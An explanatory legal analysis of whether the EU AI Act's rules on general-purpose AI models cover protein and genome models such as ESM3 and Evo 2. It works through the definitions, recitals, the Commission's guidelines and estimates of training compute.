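# Does the EU AI Act cover biological design tools?

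## What are biological design tools, and what does the AI Act regulate?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Much of it concerns software for sensitive uses such as hiring or border control, but one chapter places obligations on developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT.

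Biological design tools are AI tools that scientists use to propose new proteins, genomes and other biological designs. They are built on models trained mainly on biological data. Some biosecurity researchers fear that these tools could help someone create a more dangerous pathogen. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, list biological weapons among the risks of powerful models, but commentators disagree about whether the chapter on general-purpose models covers biological design tools at all.

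### What the models take in and give out

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are twenty common kinds, and biologists write each as a letter, so a protein fits on a line of text. One of the two chains of human insulin reads:

FVNQHLCGSHLVEALYLVCGERGFFYTPKT

Now hide the nineteenth letter:

FVNQHLCGSHLVEALYLV_GERGFFYTPKT

A protein model takes the string with the gap and outputs a probability for each of the twenty letters that could fill it. A well-trained model should put most of the probability on C, for cysteine, because insulins across species keep a cysteine there, where it forms a chemical bridge to the other chain. Developers train the model by hiding letters in millions of known proteins and adjusting its parameters to improve its guesses. The parameters come to reflect regularities of biology because these improve the guesses, so nobody has to teach the model about the bridge.

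When only one letter is hidden, the task has a known answer, but when most are hidden, the model is in effect writing a protein. ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale, does this with a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function together. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the user supplies whatever is known, such as part of a sequence or keywords for the desired function, and the model fills in the rest. The result is an amino-acid sequence or a set of atomic coordinates. A laboratory still has to make the protein and test whether it works, as ESM3's developers did with esmGFP, a fluorescent protein they designed with the model.

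Genome models do something similar with the four letters of DNA. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, reads a stretch of DNA and predicts what comes next. Users can generate new sequences with it or score how plausible an existing sequence looks. The score helps them judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, counted 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024, about half of them for protein engineering or small-molecule design. Four kinds of model are worth distinguishing for legal purposes.

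Structure predictors such as AlphaFold 2 take a protein's sequence and return its predicted shape. They don't propose new proteins, so on their own they are biological models but not design tools. Generative design tools, such as the well-known RFdiffusion, work in the opposite direction. The user specifies, for example, a site on a target molecule, and the tool proposes a protein that should bind to it. Many generative design tools do only one job.

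Biological foundation models, such as ESM3 and Evo 2, are broader. Developers train them on very large collections of sequences, and other researchers then adapt them to particular tasks. Of the 1,196 models Epoch AI examined, 253 were adaptations of an existing model, and 58 of those were based on the ESM-2 family, an earlier relative of ESM3.

Chatbots can also help with biology. They take in and produce ordinary language, and can explain a paper or troubleshoot a protocol. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead distinguishes the worry that chatbots lower the skill a novice needs to carry out an attack from the worry about biological tools. These tools are hard for novices to use at present because they require both scientific training and programming, but some could advance the scientific frontier and so make worse attacks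 possible. This distinction may not last, because a chatbot can learn to operate a biological tool on a user's behalf.

Epoch AI classes ESM3 and Evo 2 as "general-purpose" models, alongside the leading chatbots. It uses the term in a biologist's sense, for models that serve many purposes within biology, so the label does not determine whether they are "general-purpose AI models" under the Act.

### Models, systems and the Act's four layers

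The Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained core, which for ESM3 means the parameters and the code that runs them. A system is a model with further components added, such as a user interface. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk bases this distinction on Recital 97, under which models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". If someone puts ESM3 behind a web page where a biologist can paste in a sequence and download a result, the model and the web page together form an AI system.

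The distinction matters because Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market. It doesn't list providers of any other kind of model. A model too specialised to count as general-purpose can therefore come under the Act only through an AI system that someone builds around it.

The main duties come in four layers:

| Layer | What it attaches to | Applies from |
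|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | AI systems for purposes such as social scoring or the manipulation of vulnerable people | 2 February 2025; two newer bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems (Article 6, Annexes I and III) | AI systems in regulated products or in listed sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| General-purpose AI models (Article 53) | Models, whatever system they end up in | 2 August 2025 |
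| Systemic-risk tier (Article 55) | The general-purpose models with the most advanced capabilities, or with an equivalent impact | 2 August 2025 |

The Act also sets labelling rules for chatbots and synthetic media. It places no obligations on systems outside these categories, and when the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would fall outside them.

None of the Act's prohibitions concerns biology. The Act also has rules for high-risk systems, but it defines "high-risk" more narrowly than the ordinary sense of the term, which would include a tool that might help design a pathogen.

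### Why protein design software is not a high-risk system

Annex I lists EU product-safety laws on goods such as toys, lifts, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples like blood). For the main part of that list, an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party assessment. Software that proposes protein sequences to a research laboratory does not meet these conditions. Any medicine that results must comply with medicines law, but Annex I does not include that law, and approval of a drug is not an inspection of the software that suggested it.

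Biological models can become part of a high-risk system when somebody builds them into a regulated product. A company that sells software built on a genome model to report disease-causing variants in patients' DNA may well be selling an in vitro diagnostic. The company, rather than the model's original developer, would then be the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25(4) would require the developer to have a written agreement with the company on information and technical access. Developers who publish a component under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

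Annex III classifies AI systems by their use. The law firm DLA Piper's overview, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, lists the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Neither scientific research nor biosecurity is among them. Here too, a biological model could have a listed use, for instance if an insurer used a system that reads genomes to price health insurance. The rules would then serve to protect the customer from unfair treatment.

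Halstead gives two reasons why biological tools are unlikely to count as high-risk under Annex III. First, the list does not include weapons capability. Second, it classifies systems by the use the provider intends, and no developer of these tools intends them for weapons. The second reason is more fundamental, because Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The safety component test does not help either, since it covers components that are there to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger people, and a design tool that helped a malicious user would be working as built.

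The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. Adding a ninth area for biological design would require the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. The Commission can use its guidelines on high-risk classification, published in draft in May 2026, to interpret Annex III but not to add to it.

A particular product built on a protein model can be high-risk for reasons related to patients or insurance, but protein design software as such is not.

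### What the general-purpose tiers require

The Act could therefore bind the developer of a biological model mainly through its chapter on general-purpose AI models. The duties in the chapter's lower tier are mostly paperwork. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must cover the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 53*), but this tier does not require a provider to find out whether its model could help to make a weapon. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, unless they publish the model's parameters under a free and open-source licence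 and the model is not in the systemic-risk tier.

Article 55 sets out the duties relevant to biosecurity, which apply to providers of models in the systemic-risk tier. These providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

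This would be a large change for most biological models. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95% of leading language models and in 1.4% of the other biological models. Only 2.5% of all the models in its database had a documented risk assessment before release. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the data, though staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard. Developers may also take precautions without documenting them. Even so, the gap is too wide for poor record-keeping to explain much of it.

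Article 55's requirement for adversarial testing would also be awkward to apply to biological tools. Adversarial testing of a chatbot mostly checks whether it will pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have. Halstead points out that testing a biological tool may itself produce new dangerous knowledge, and that confirming the result could require experiments that nobody should run. He prefers to start with assessments based on published literature.

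### Enforcement, and what the 2026 amendments changed

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through the AI Office. Its enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model through an interface or its source code (Article 92), and require a provider to comply, mitigate a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

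Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a university laboratory or a young biotechnology company, the cap is €15 million. Article 99, which governs fines for most other breaches of the Act, caps small companies' fines at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but Article 101 has no such exception.

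In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the high-risk rules to the dates in the table, narrowed the definition of a safety component and added the two newer prohibitions. It did not change the core provisions on general-purpose AI: the definitions in Article 3(63) to (65), the classification rules and duties in Articles 51 to 55, the Commission's powers in Articles 88 to 94, and the fines in Article 101. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, also shows no change to those three definitions.

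Two changes are peripheral to the regime. The Commission can no longer approve codes of practice by a formal implementing act, and instead assesses them and publishes its view of their adequacy. The AI Office also gained wider exclusive authority over AI systems that contain a general-purpose model made by the same provider or a company in the same group. If ESM3 were a general-purpose model, the AI Office would generally supervise EvolutionaryScale's own web service for it. If it is not, national authorities are responsible for whatever rules apply to that service.

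### Generality comes before danger

Article 51 applies only to general-purpose AI models. It places such a model in the systemic-risk tier if the model has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation).

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and a systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. These definitions also require a model to be general-purpose, so a specialised model cannot pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense, whatever harm it could do.

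Qureshi and colleagues call the result a "regulatory blind spot". They argue that ESM3 should be subject to the Article 55 duties and conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it. They base their view of the danger on a judgement, which they call subjective, about which steps towards a weapon the model might make easier. They also cite other researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. The legal point holds whoever is right about the risk, because the Commission would have to show that a hazardous specialised model was general before it could take the hazard into account.

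This order of questions causes few problems for chatbots, since the models with the widest abilities also tend to have the most knowledge of biology. That link is much weaker among biological models. Halstead observes that some potentially risky tools perform only a narrow range of tasks even within biology, and those cannot be general-purpose models on any plausible reading. ESM3 and Evo 2 are harder to classify because they perform many different tasks, all within biology.

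## Does the Act's own definition include protein and genome models?

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by what it can do. The full wording, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces alongside other official definitions, sets three conditions. The model:

- "displays significant generality"
- "is capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks"
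- "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications"

The definition does not list fields or mention language or any other kind of data. It also applies in the same way however a model is released. For example, anyone can download the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, while EvolutionaryScale offers the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters only through an online interface. The definition excludes models that a developer is still using for research, development or prototyping before release.

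The definition also mentions models trained on a lot of data through large-scale self-supervision, in which a model learns from the data itself, as a protein model does when it predicts hidden letters. This is an example rather than a fourth condition, because the words "including where" introduce it. Self-supervision is therefore neither required for a model to be general-purpose nor enough on its own. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024), a paper on the Act's requirements for large models, does list this kind of training among the conditions.

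### Downstream uses and distinct tasks

ESM3 easily meets the condition about downstream systems, as Qureshi and colleagues argue, because other software can use its output to rank candidate proteins, screen mutations or improve a protein's stability. Epoch AI counted 58 adaptations of ESM-2, ESM3's older relative, which suggests that ESM-2 meets the condition too. But the condition excludes very little, because a program that does only one thing well can also be built into many other systems.

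The condition about tasks is harder to assess. Qureshi and colleagues list five things ESM3 does: generating new sequences, predicting structures, annotating function, supporting repeated rounds of design, and inverse folding, which means finding a sequence that would fold into a given shape.

ESM3's tasks look distinct when counted by what people use the model to do, which is how the definition has to count them. Inverse folding is the reverse of structure prediction, and finding out what an unfamiliar protein does is a different problem from designing a new enzyme. Counting by method would reduce them all to one task, filling in the missing parts of a protein, because ESM3 does each by predicting whatever the user has left blank. But a chatbot would then also have only one task, predicting the next piece of text, and the definition would exclude the models that legislators wrote it for.

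It is harder to tell whether five tasks make a "wide range", because the Act gives no number. A structure predictor performs far fewer tasks, but a chatbot that can draft contracts, write code and explain chemistry performs far more. ESM3 should meet the "competently" requirement more easily, since a model doesn't have to be the best at anything to meet it, and Qureshi and colleagues cite peer-reviewed work that presents ESM3 as state of the art in protein design.

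The case for including Evo 2 is similar. It scores mutations and generates sequences, and because it works on DNA, it covers protein-coding genes and the DNA that controls them.

The narrower tools fail this condition. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the gap they identify for ESM3 could also affect AlphaFold and RFdiffusion, which have broad uses, but a tool can have a wide range of uses without performing a wide range of tasks. AlphaFold 2 performs one task, predicting protein structures, even though drug companies, university laboratories and plant breeders may all want those structures for quite different reasons.

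### What "significant generality" could add

The remaining condition, "significant generality", is the vaguest. The Act does not define the term, and a law firm's note on LexBlog points out that the Act gives providers no specific criteria for deciding whether their model is general-purpose.

The phrase "significant generality" can be read in two ways. It could sum up the condition about tasks, so that any model that can perform a wide enough range of distinct tasks has significant generality, and ESM3 would need to pass only that one test. Or it could be a separate requirement for something beyond a wide range of tasks. The obvious candidate is breadth of subject matter, which ESM3 has little of.

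The drafting gives some support to the second reading. The definition joins the two conditions with "and", and lawyers generally presume that each part of a definition adds something to its meaning. On the other hand, "significant" implies a matter of degree, so a model can be significantly general without being able to do most things.

The recitals in the Act's preamble can help interpret its definition, but they have limited legal force. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU law is not binding and cannot justify a departure from the law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a preamble cannot justify interpreting a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording.

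Within those limits, recitals can matter a good deal, because the Court interprets a provision by its wording, context and purpose, and recitals are evidence of context and purpose. They carry the most weight where the wording is open to interpretation, as it is here, so a recital could decide whether ESM3 counts as a general-purpose model. A recital could not make a single-task model general-purpose, or exempt a model that clearly meets the conditions in Article 3(63).

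### Recitals 97 to 99

Recital 97 helps little on this point because it repeats the article's wording without explaining it. In the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union, the recital calls for a definition based on a model's "key functional characteristics" and names generality and the capability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

Recital 98 is the best argument for inclusion. It concerns models "with at least a billion of parameters" trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Such models "should be considered to display significant generality" and to perform a wide range of tasks competently. Every version of ESM3 is large enough, and Qureshi and colleagues report training data of 771 billion tokens, the small units into which data is divided. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters. The recital does not require the data to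 be human language.

Some lawyers read this literally. *EU AI Act*, the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of providers' duties, treats self-supervised models with at least a billion parameters as general-purpose. On that view, ESM3 and Evo 2 meet two of the three conditions at once and easily meet the third.

I don't think recital 98 alone can settle whether the definition includes protein and genome models, and its opening is tentative: a model's generality "could, inter alia, also be determined by a number of parameters".

 

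Parameter count is also a poor guide to generality in biology. The ESM-2 family runs from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, and its developers trained all the versions in the same way for the same purposes. A literal reading of Recital 98 would make only the largest versions general-purpose, although the versions differ mainly in accuracy. It would also include a billion-parameter model that can only forecast the weather. Such a model fails the condition about tasks in Article 3(63), and the article prevails over the recital. Recital 98 is better read as an indication of generality that a developer could rebut by showing that its model is narrow. This would be easy for AlphaFold 2's developers but harder for EvolutionaryScale, because it presents ESM3 as a model that handles sequence, structure and function together.

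Recital 99 is weak evidence against including protein and genome models. It describes large generative models as "a typical example" of general-purpose AI because they allow flexible generation of content, "such as in the form of text, audio, images or video". Qureshi and colleagues infer that legislators had in mind the very broad capabilities that come with human language. That is a fair inference about what legislators were picturing in 2024, but a typical example doesn't limit the category, and "such as" leaves the list of content types open.

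A court would be unlikely to accept the argument that ESM3 fits recital 99 because a protein sequence is a line of text. Recital 105 discusses models that generate "text, images, and other content" in connection with artists, authors and other creators, which suggests that "content" means things people read, watch or listen to.

In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the final Code and the Guidelines, the European Commission took a fairly relaxed view of these recitals. It accepted that a model can be general within a single modality (one type of data) "if the modality is flexible enough", and added that the same may be true of models developed or modified to be good at a number of tasks in a specific domain. The word "developed" fits a model built for one domain from the start, as ESM3 was, although the most natural example is a chatbot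 adapted for medicine, which keeps its wider abilities. The answers are not binding, and in its Guidelines the Commission has since adopted a criterion based on compute and language.

### Generative tools and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reading

In an older and simpler interpretation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wrote in *Risky Business* that the EU requires developers of generative AI to disclose safety information, and that generative AI includes biological design tools. It added that the Act obliges developers to ensure their models cannot generate illegal content, which could include information about developing bioweapons.

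NTI is right that many biological design tools are generative in the technical sense, because they produce new sequences or structures. But the Act's documentation duties attach to general-purpose AI models, and the definition of those models in Article 3(63) does not contain the word "generative". A tool that designs only proteins that bind to a chosen target is generative but narrow. Conversely, *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* notes that a foundation model can be widely applicable without generating data. Recital 99 links generation to generality only by giving large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose AI model.

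The duty to prevent illegal content does not appear in Article 53 or Article 55. The European Parliament proposed a similar duty in June 2023 in its draft Article 28b, which would have required providers of foundation models used for generative AI to have safeguards against producing content that breaches EU law. NTI's description is closer to that draft than to the adopted Act, which may explain the mismatch. Under the adopted Act, only providers in the systemic-risk tier must assess and mitigate the risk that their models help someone make a weapon.

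But in the same article, NTI warned that rules based on training compute might miss specialised biological design tools, because these tools need less compute than chatbots to become capable.

### Is generality within biology enough?

The remaining dispute, which predates the Guidelines, is whether a model can be general-purpose when all its tasks belong to one domain. Moulange, Nelson and Wünn addressed it in January 2025 in *Biological tools and the EU AI Act*. According to Qureshi and colleagues' summary, the report concludes that the Act's framework does not easily accommodate domain-specific foundation models.

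The case for including protein and genome models starts from the Act's wording. Legislators required that a model be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. They could have added "across different domains" but did not. ESM3 replaces several specialised programs and can switch between their tasks with little retraining. Qureshi and colleagues consider it general for this reason, while accepting that its generality does not extend beyond biology.

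The purpose of the chapter also supports including protein and genome models. Under recital 101, providers of general-purpose models have a particular responsibility because other companies build a range of systems on their models and need to understand them. A company that builds on ESM3 is in the same position as one that builds on a chatbot, since every product built on ESM3 may inherit its flaws. Recital 110 mentions biological weapons and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, so legislators were evidently thinking about biology when they wrote this part of the Act, but this doesn't prove that they meant to cover protein and genome models, because chatbots can also raise biological risks and process sequences.

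The first argument against including these models is that "general-purpose" ordinarily means the opposite of specialised, and a model that works only on proteins is specialised. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a guide for software developers, reads the Act as dividing AI into general-purpose AI and everything else, for which it coins the term "specific-purpose AI". If generality within a domain were enough, a model could count as general-purpose just because its domain was defined narrowly. A protein model would be general within protein science, and an antibody model would be general within antibody science. The definition would then exclude hardly any models, which would defeat its purpose.

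EU legislators also had an example of a rule that specifically covered biological models. According to NTI, the US executive order on AI of October 2023 applied reporting requirements to models trained primarily on biological data at a compute threshold a thousand times lower than for other models. The EU adopted its Act the following year without a comparable rule, so it is reasonable to infer that it did not set out to regulate these models as a class.

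The argument about shrinking domains is weaker than it first appears, because a model must perform a wide range of distinct tasks however narrowly its domain is drawn. An antibody model probably doesn't, even if it counts as general within antibody science. So a court could include ESM3 without including every specialised model.

The ordinary meaning of "general-purpose" is a harder objection to answer. Supporters of inclusion can argue that ESM3 serves many purposes because people design proteins for medicine, industry and basic research, but as with AlphaFold 2, a variety of uses is little evidence of what the model itself can do. Their stronger argument is recital 98, which does not limit the type of data and which ESM3 satisfies on its face.

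ESM3 and Evo 2 could plausibly count as general-purpose AI models under the Act's definition, but the arguments on both sides are inconclusive. The answer depends mostly on whether "significant generality" requires a model to cover a broad range of subjects. Single-task tools fall outside the definition either way.

### How the question could reach the Court

Providers have to make the first assessment of their own models, and the AI Office can disagree with them. But as Qureshi and colleagues note, the Commission acknowledges in its Guidelines that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

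The most direct route would be a challenge by a provider. If the Commission fined the developer of a biological model for failing to meet the duties in Article 53, the developer could contest the fine before the EU courts and argue that its model is not general-purpose. The Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so there has been little time for such a case to arise. This route also depends on the Commission taking the broad view of the definition, since it will have no reason to fine the developers of biological models if it regards those models as outside the chapter.

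A national court could also refer the question to the Court of Justice during a dispute between private parties. For example, a company that builds a diagnostic product on an openly licensed genome model might ask the developer for technical information under Article 25(4). The developer could rely on the open-source exemption, and the company could reply that the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. The court would then have to decide whether the genome model is one. But the high-risk rules for diagnostic products do not apply until August 2028, so such a dispute is unlikely to produce an answer soon.

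## How do the Commission's guidelines treat models that do not generate human language?

Article 3(63) gives developers few measurable criteria. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a simpler test in July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. The test is based on how much compute was used to train a model and what kind of output the model produces. On the ordinary reading, ESM3 and Evo 2 do not meet the output criterion because they produce proteins and DNA. But the Commission allowed for exceptions, and commentators disagree about whether a biological model can qualify as one.

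### The test in paragraphs 17 to 20

Under the Commission's "indicative criterion" in paragraph 17, a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either "generate language", written or spoken, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission based its threshold of 10^23 FLOP on recital 98, which links generality to a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. Training compute is usually proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single threshold can reflect both. The Commission says training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. It concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it may take benchmarks into account in future.

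In paragraph 19, the Commission justifies the output requirement by saying that models that generate language can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Text-to-image and text-to-video models usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual output for many kinds of task. The Commission therefore uses language output to predict whether a model has a wide range of capabilities.

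Under paragraph 20, a model that passes the test is not a general-purpose AI model if it "exceptionally" lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that fails the test still counts as a general-purpose AI model if it "exceptionally" has significant generality and can competently perform such a range of tasks.

The Commission applies the two paragraphs together in its examples. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to transcribe speech passes the test because it generates text, but the Commission places it outside the definition if transcription is all it does well. A chess model trained with the same compute fails the test and is also too narrow to meet the definition. The Commission reasons the same way about a model for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems".

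None of the Commission's examples concerns biology. Qureshi and colleagues think that the one about weather and physical systems closely matches ESM3. The comparison is reasonable because a protein is a physical system. But under the guidelines, the example confirms that a model is excluded only if the model can do nothing beyond a narrow set of tasks, and supporters of inclusion deny that ESM3 is narrow.

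Another example, closer to how ESM3 works, is a model trained specifically to fill in damaged or missing parts of images. It is out of scope if that is all it can do competently. Its output is always a repaired picture. ESM3 also fills in missing parts, but it may produce a predicted structure, a new sequence or a label for a protein's function, depending on which part was missing. It is unclear from the examples whether that is enough variety to bring ESM3 into scope.

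### How much weight the Guidelines carry

The Guidelines do not bind providers, and in paragraph 9 the Commission says that "a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary". Paragraph 17 is weaker still, because the Commission presents it as only an indication of its own view.

The Guidelines matter in practice because the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, and it is the only body that enforces these rules. A developer whose protein model generates no language can reasonably conclude from paragraph 17 that the Commission is unlikely to pursue it. However, the Commission could still rely on paragraph 20, and a court could find that the Act covers the model regardless of the Guidelines.

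The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 would also have until 2 August 2027 to comply, because Article 111(3) sets that deadline for providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. ESM3 came out in June 2024 and Evo 2 in February 2025.

The Commission can amend or withdraw the Guidelines at any time and has promised to review them as technology and the market develop. Its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), has the text of 18 July 2025 and lists no revision. Qureshi and colleagues still relied on that text in May 2026 and cite no later Commission guidance on applying it to biological models.

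### Is a protein sequence a language?

Melissa Hopkins, a policy adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thinks some biological models already pass the test. In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025), she points out that the Commission wrote "generate language" without specifying human language. The largest version of ESM3 takes in and generates strings of amino acids, and different combinations have different meanings, much as different combinations of words do in English. Evo 2 does the same with DNA. The Commission mentions "natural language" only in its examples, which she does not regard as exhaustive.

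Developers talk about their models in the same way. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao et al., 2024), which introduced ESM3, describes "a fundamental language of protein biology" that large language models can learn.

A footnote to paragraph 17, which Hopkins doesn't cite, gives her some further support. In it, the Commission understands "text" to include computer code. Code is not a language people speak, so "text" must mean more than ordinary prose.

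Qureshi and colleagues read the same paragraphs as referring to human language. They rely mainly on paragraph 19, where the Commission mentions speech and describes abilities they regard as tied to human language: communicating with people, storing knowledge in a form people can use, and reasoning in a way people can follow.

Their reading is better. In its example of a model in scope, the Commission describes the training material as "natural language data (i.e. text)", which equates text with natural language. Code fits that description more easily than protein sequences do, because people write, read and discuss code, and chatbots are trained on it alongside prose.

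The purpose of the language requirement also suggests that amino-acid sequences don't count as language. The Commission chose language because a model that generates it can usually do many other things. Generating amino-acid sequences is a much weaker sign of broad ability, since plenty of tools that do so have a single job, such as designing proteins that bind to a target. If any string of symbols with rules counted as language, written chess moves would too, and the Commission's chess example would make little sense.

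Hopkins replies that ESM3 does communicate, store knowledge and reason, but in terms of proteins. She has a point about knowledge, because the model's parameters hold a great deal of biology. Hayes and colleagues also say that ESM3 "reasons over" sequence, structure and function, but they describe a model that predicts any of these from the others. A user can't ask it why it proposed a particular protein and get an explanation.

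Her reading would also classify biological tools oddly. A model that outputs sequences would count as generating language, while RFdiffusion, which outputs the shape of a new protein as coordinates, would not. That difference in output has little to do with how general a tool is or how much harm it could do.

Qureshi and colleagues overstate one fact in their favour when they write that ESM3 receives no human-language input at any stage. Users can prompt it with English keywords for a protein's function. The supplement to the version published in *Science* (Hayes 2025) describes a vocabulary of 68,103 keywords, which are single words and word pairs from the descriptions in protein databases. The model also predicts a protein's function, and a small separate network turns its predictions back into keywords.

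The argument that ESM3 generates language because its keywords are text would be weak. The keywords are labels for parts of a protein, and ESM3 can't put them together into a sentence. The Commission's examples also include a sound-effects model that can produce poor-quality speech, and it is out of scope if sound effects are the only thing it does competently.

### Which models pass the compute threshold?

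For large language models of the usual design, known as transformers, the Commission accepts a standard approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The factor of 6 is used because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Repeated data counts toward D each time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, the developers ran 61 billion tokens through a model 164 times, so the Commission counts about 10 trillion tokens.

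Commentators disagree about ESM3's training compute. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version (1.4 billion parameters) and conclude that even this version is well over the threshold. Hopkins gives 10^24 FLOP for the largest version (98 billion parameters).

The formula shows that Qureshi and colleagues' figure can't be right. To use that much compute, a model with 1.4 billion parameters would have to process about 127 trillion tokens:

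1.07 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 1.4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.27 × 10^14

ESM3's training data contains 771 billion unique tokens, so the developers would have had to run all of it through the model about 165 times. But Hayes and colleagues give the compute figure for ESM3 "at its largest scale", and EvolutionaryScale lists 10^24 FLOP on its website alongside the 98 billion parameters of its largest model.

The token counts for each version in Hayes's supplement confirm this. The largest version processed about 1.8 trillion tokens, and 6 × 98 billion × 1.8 trillion is 1.06 × 10^24, almost exactly the published figure. The supplement also lists two 1.4-billion-parameter versions with longer training, on 300 billion tokens each. One of them is ESM3 Open, the version anyone can download.

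The table applies both parts of paragraph 17 to the named models. It also includes 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the Act presumes a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk tier.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Generates human language, or images or video from text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, smallest | 1.4 billion | 75 billion | 6.7 × 10^20 | No | No | No |
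| ESM3 Open | 1.4 billion | 300 billion | about 2.5 × 10^21 | No | No | No |
| ESM3, medium | 7 billion | 560 billion | about 2.4 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| ESM3, largest | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Evo 2, largest | 40 billion | about 9 trillion | about 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| xTrimo | 100 billion | uncertain | uncertain | Very likely | No | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | Uncertain | No | No |
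| RFdiffusion | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | Uncertain | No | No |

The Evo 2 figure is an estimate. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports training on 9 trillion DNA base pairs, while NVIDIA, which helped build the model, gives 8.85 trillion for the dataset. NVIDIA also describes an architecture that differs from a transformer, so the formula is only approximate. These uncertainties do not affect the result, because the estimate is more than twenty times the lower threshold and less than a quarter of the upper one.

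No biological model is clearly the largest in 2026. Evo 2 was the largest fully open one at its release, according to the Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026). Epoch AI's 2026 survey lists Evo 2 and the 100-billion-parameter xTrimo among the largest biology-specific models. A model of xTrimo's size passes 10^23 FLOP after training on 167 billion tokens, but would need nearly 17 trillion to reach 10^25.

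Newer models could have overtaken both. Basecamp Research, a company that collects genetic data for drug discovery, released its EDEN foundation models in January 2026. A model trained on as much data as Evo 2 would reach 10^25 FLOP only with about 185 billion parameters, more than four times Evo 2's size.

Epoch AI's survey puts the largest biology-specific training runs at about 10^24 FLOP, but it covers only models from September 2024 onwards, so it gives no compute figures for the older AlphaFold 2 and RFdiffusion. The missing figures hardly matter for paragraph 17, because neither tool generates language or pictures.

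### What follows if only the largest ESM3 passes

Even if the Commission accepted that proteins are a language, paragraph 17 would cover only the largest version of ESM3. The medium version used about a quarter of the threshold compute, and ESM3 Open about a fortieth. This limit doesn't undermine Hopkins's argument, which is based on the largest version. But her argument doesn't extend to the version that most worries Qureshi and colleagues, which they studied because a malicious user could most easily copy and run it.

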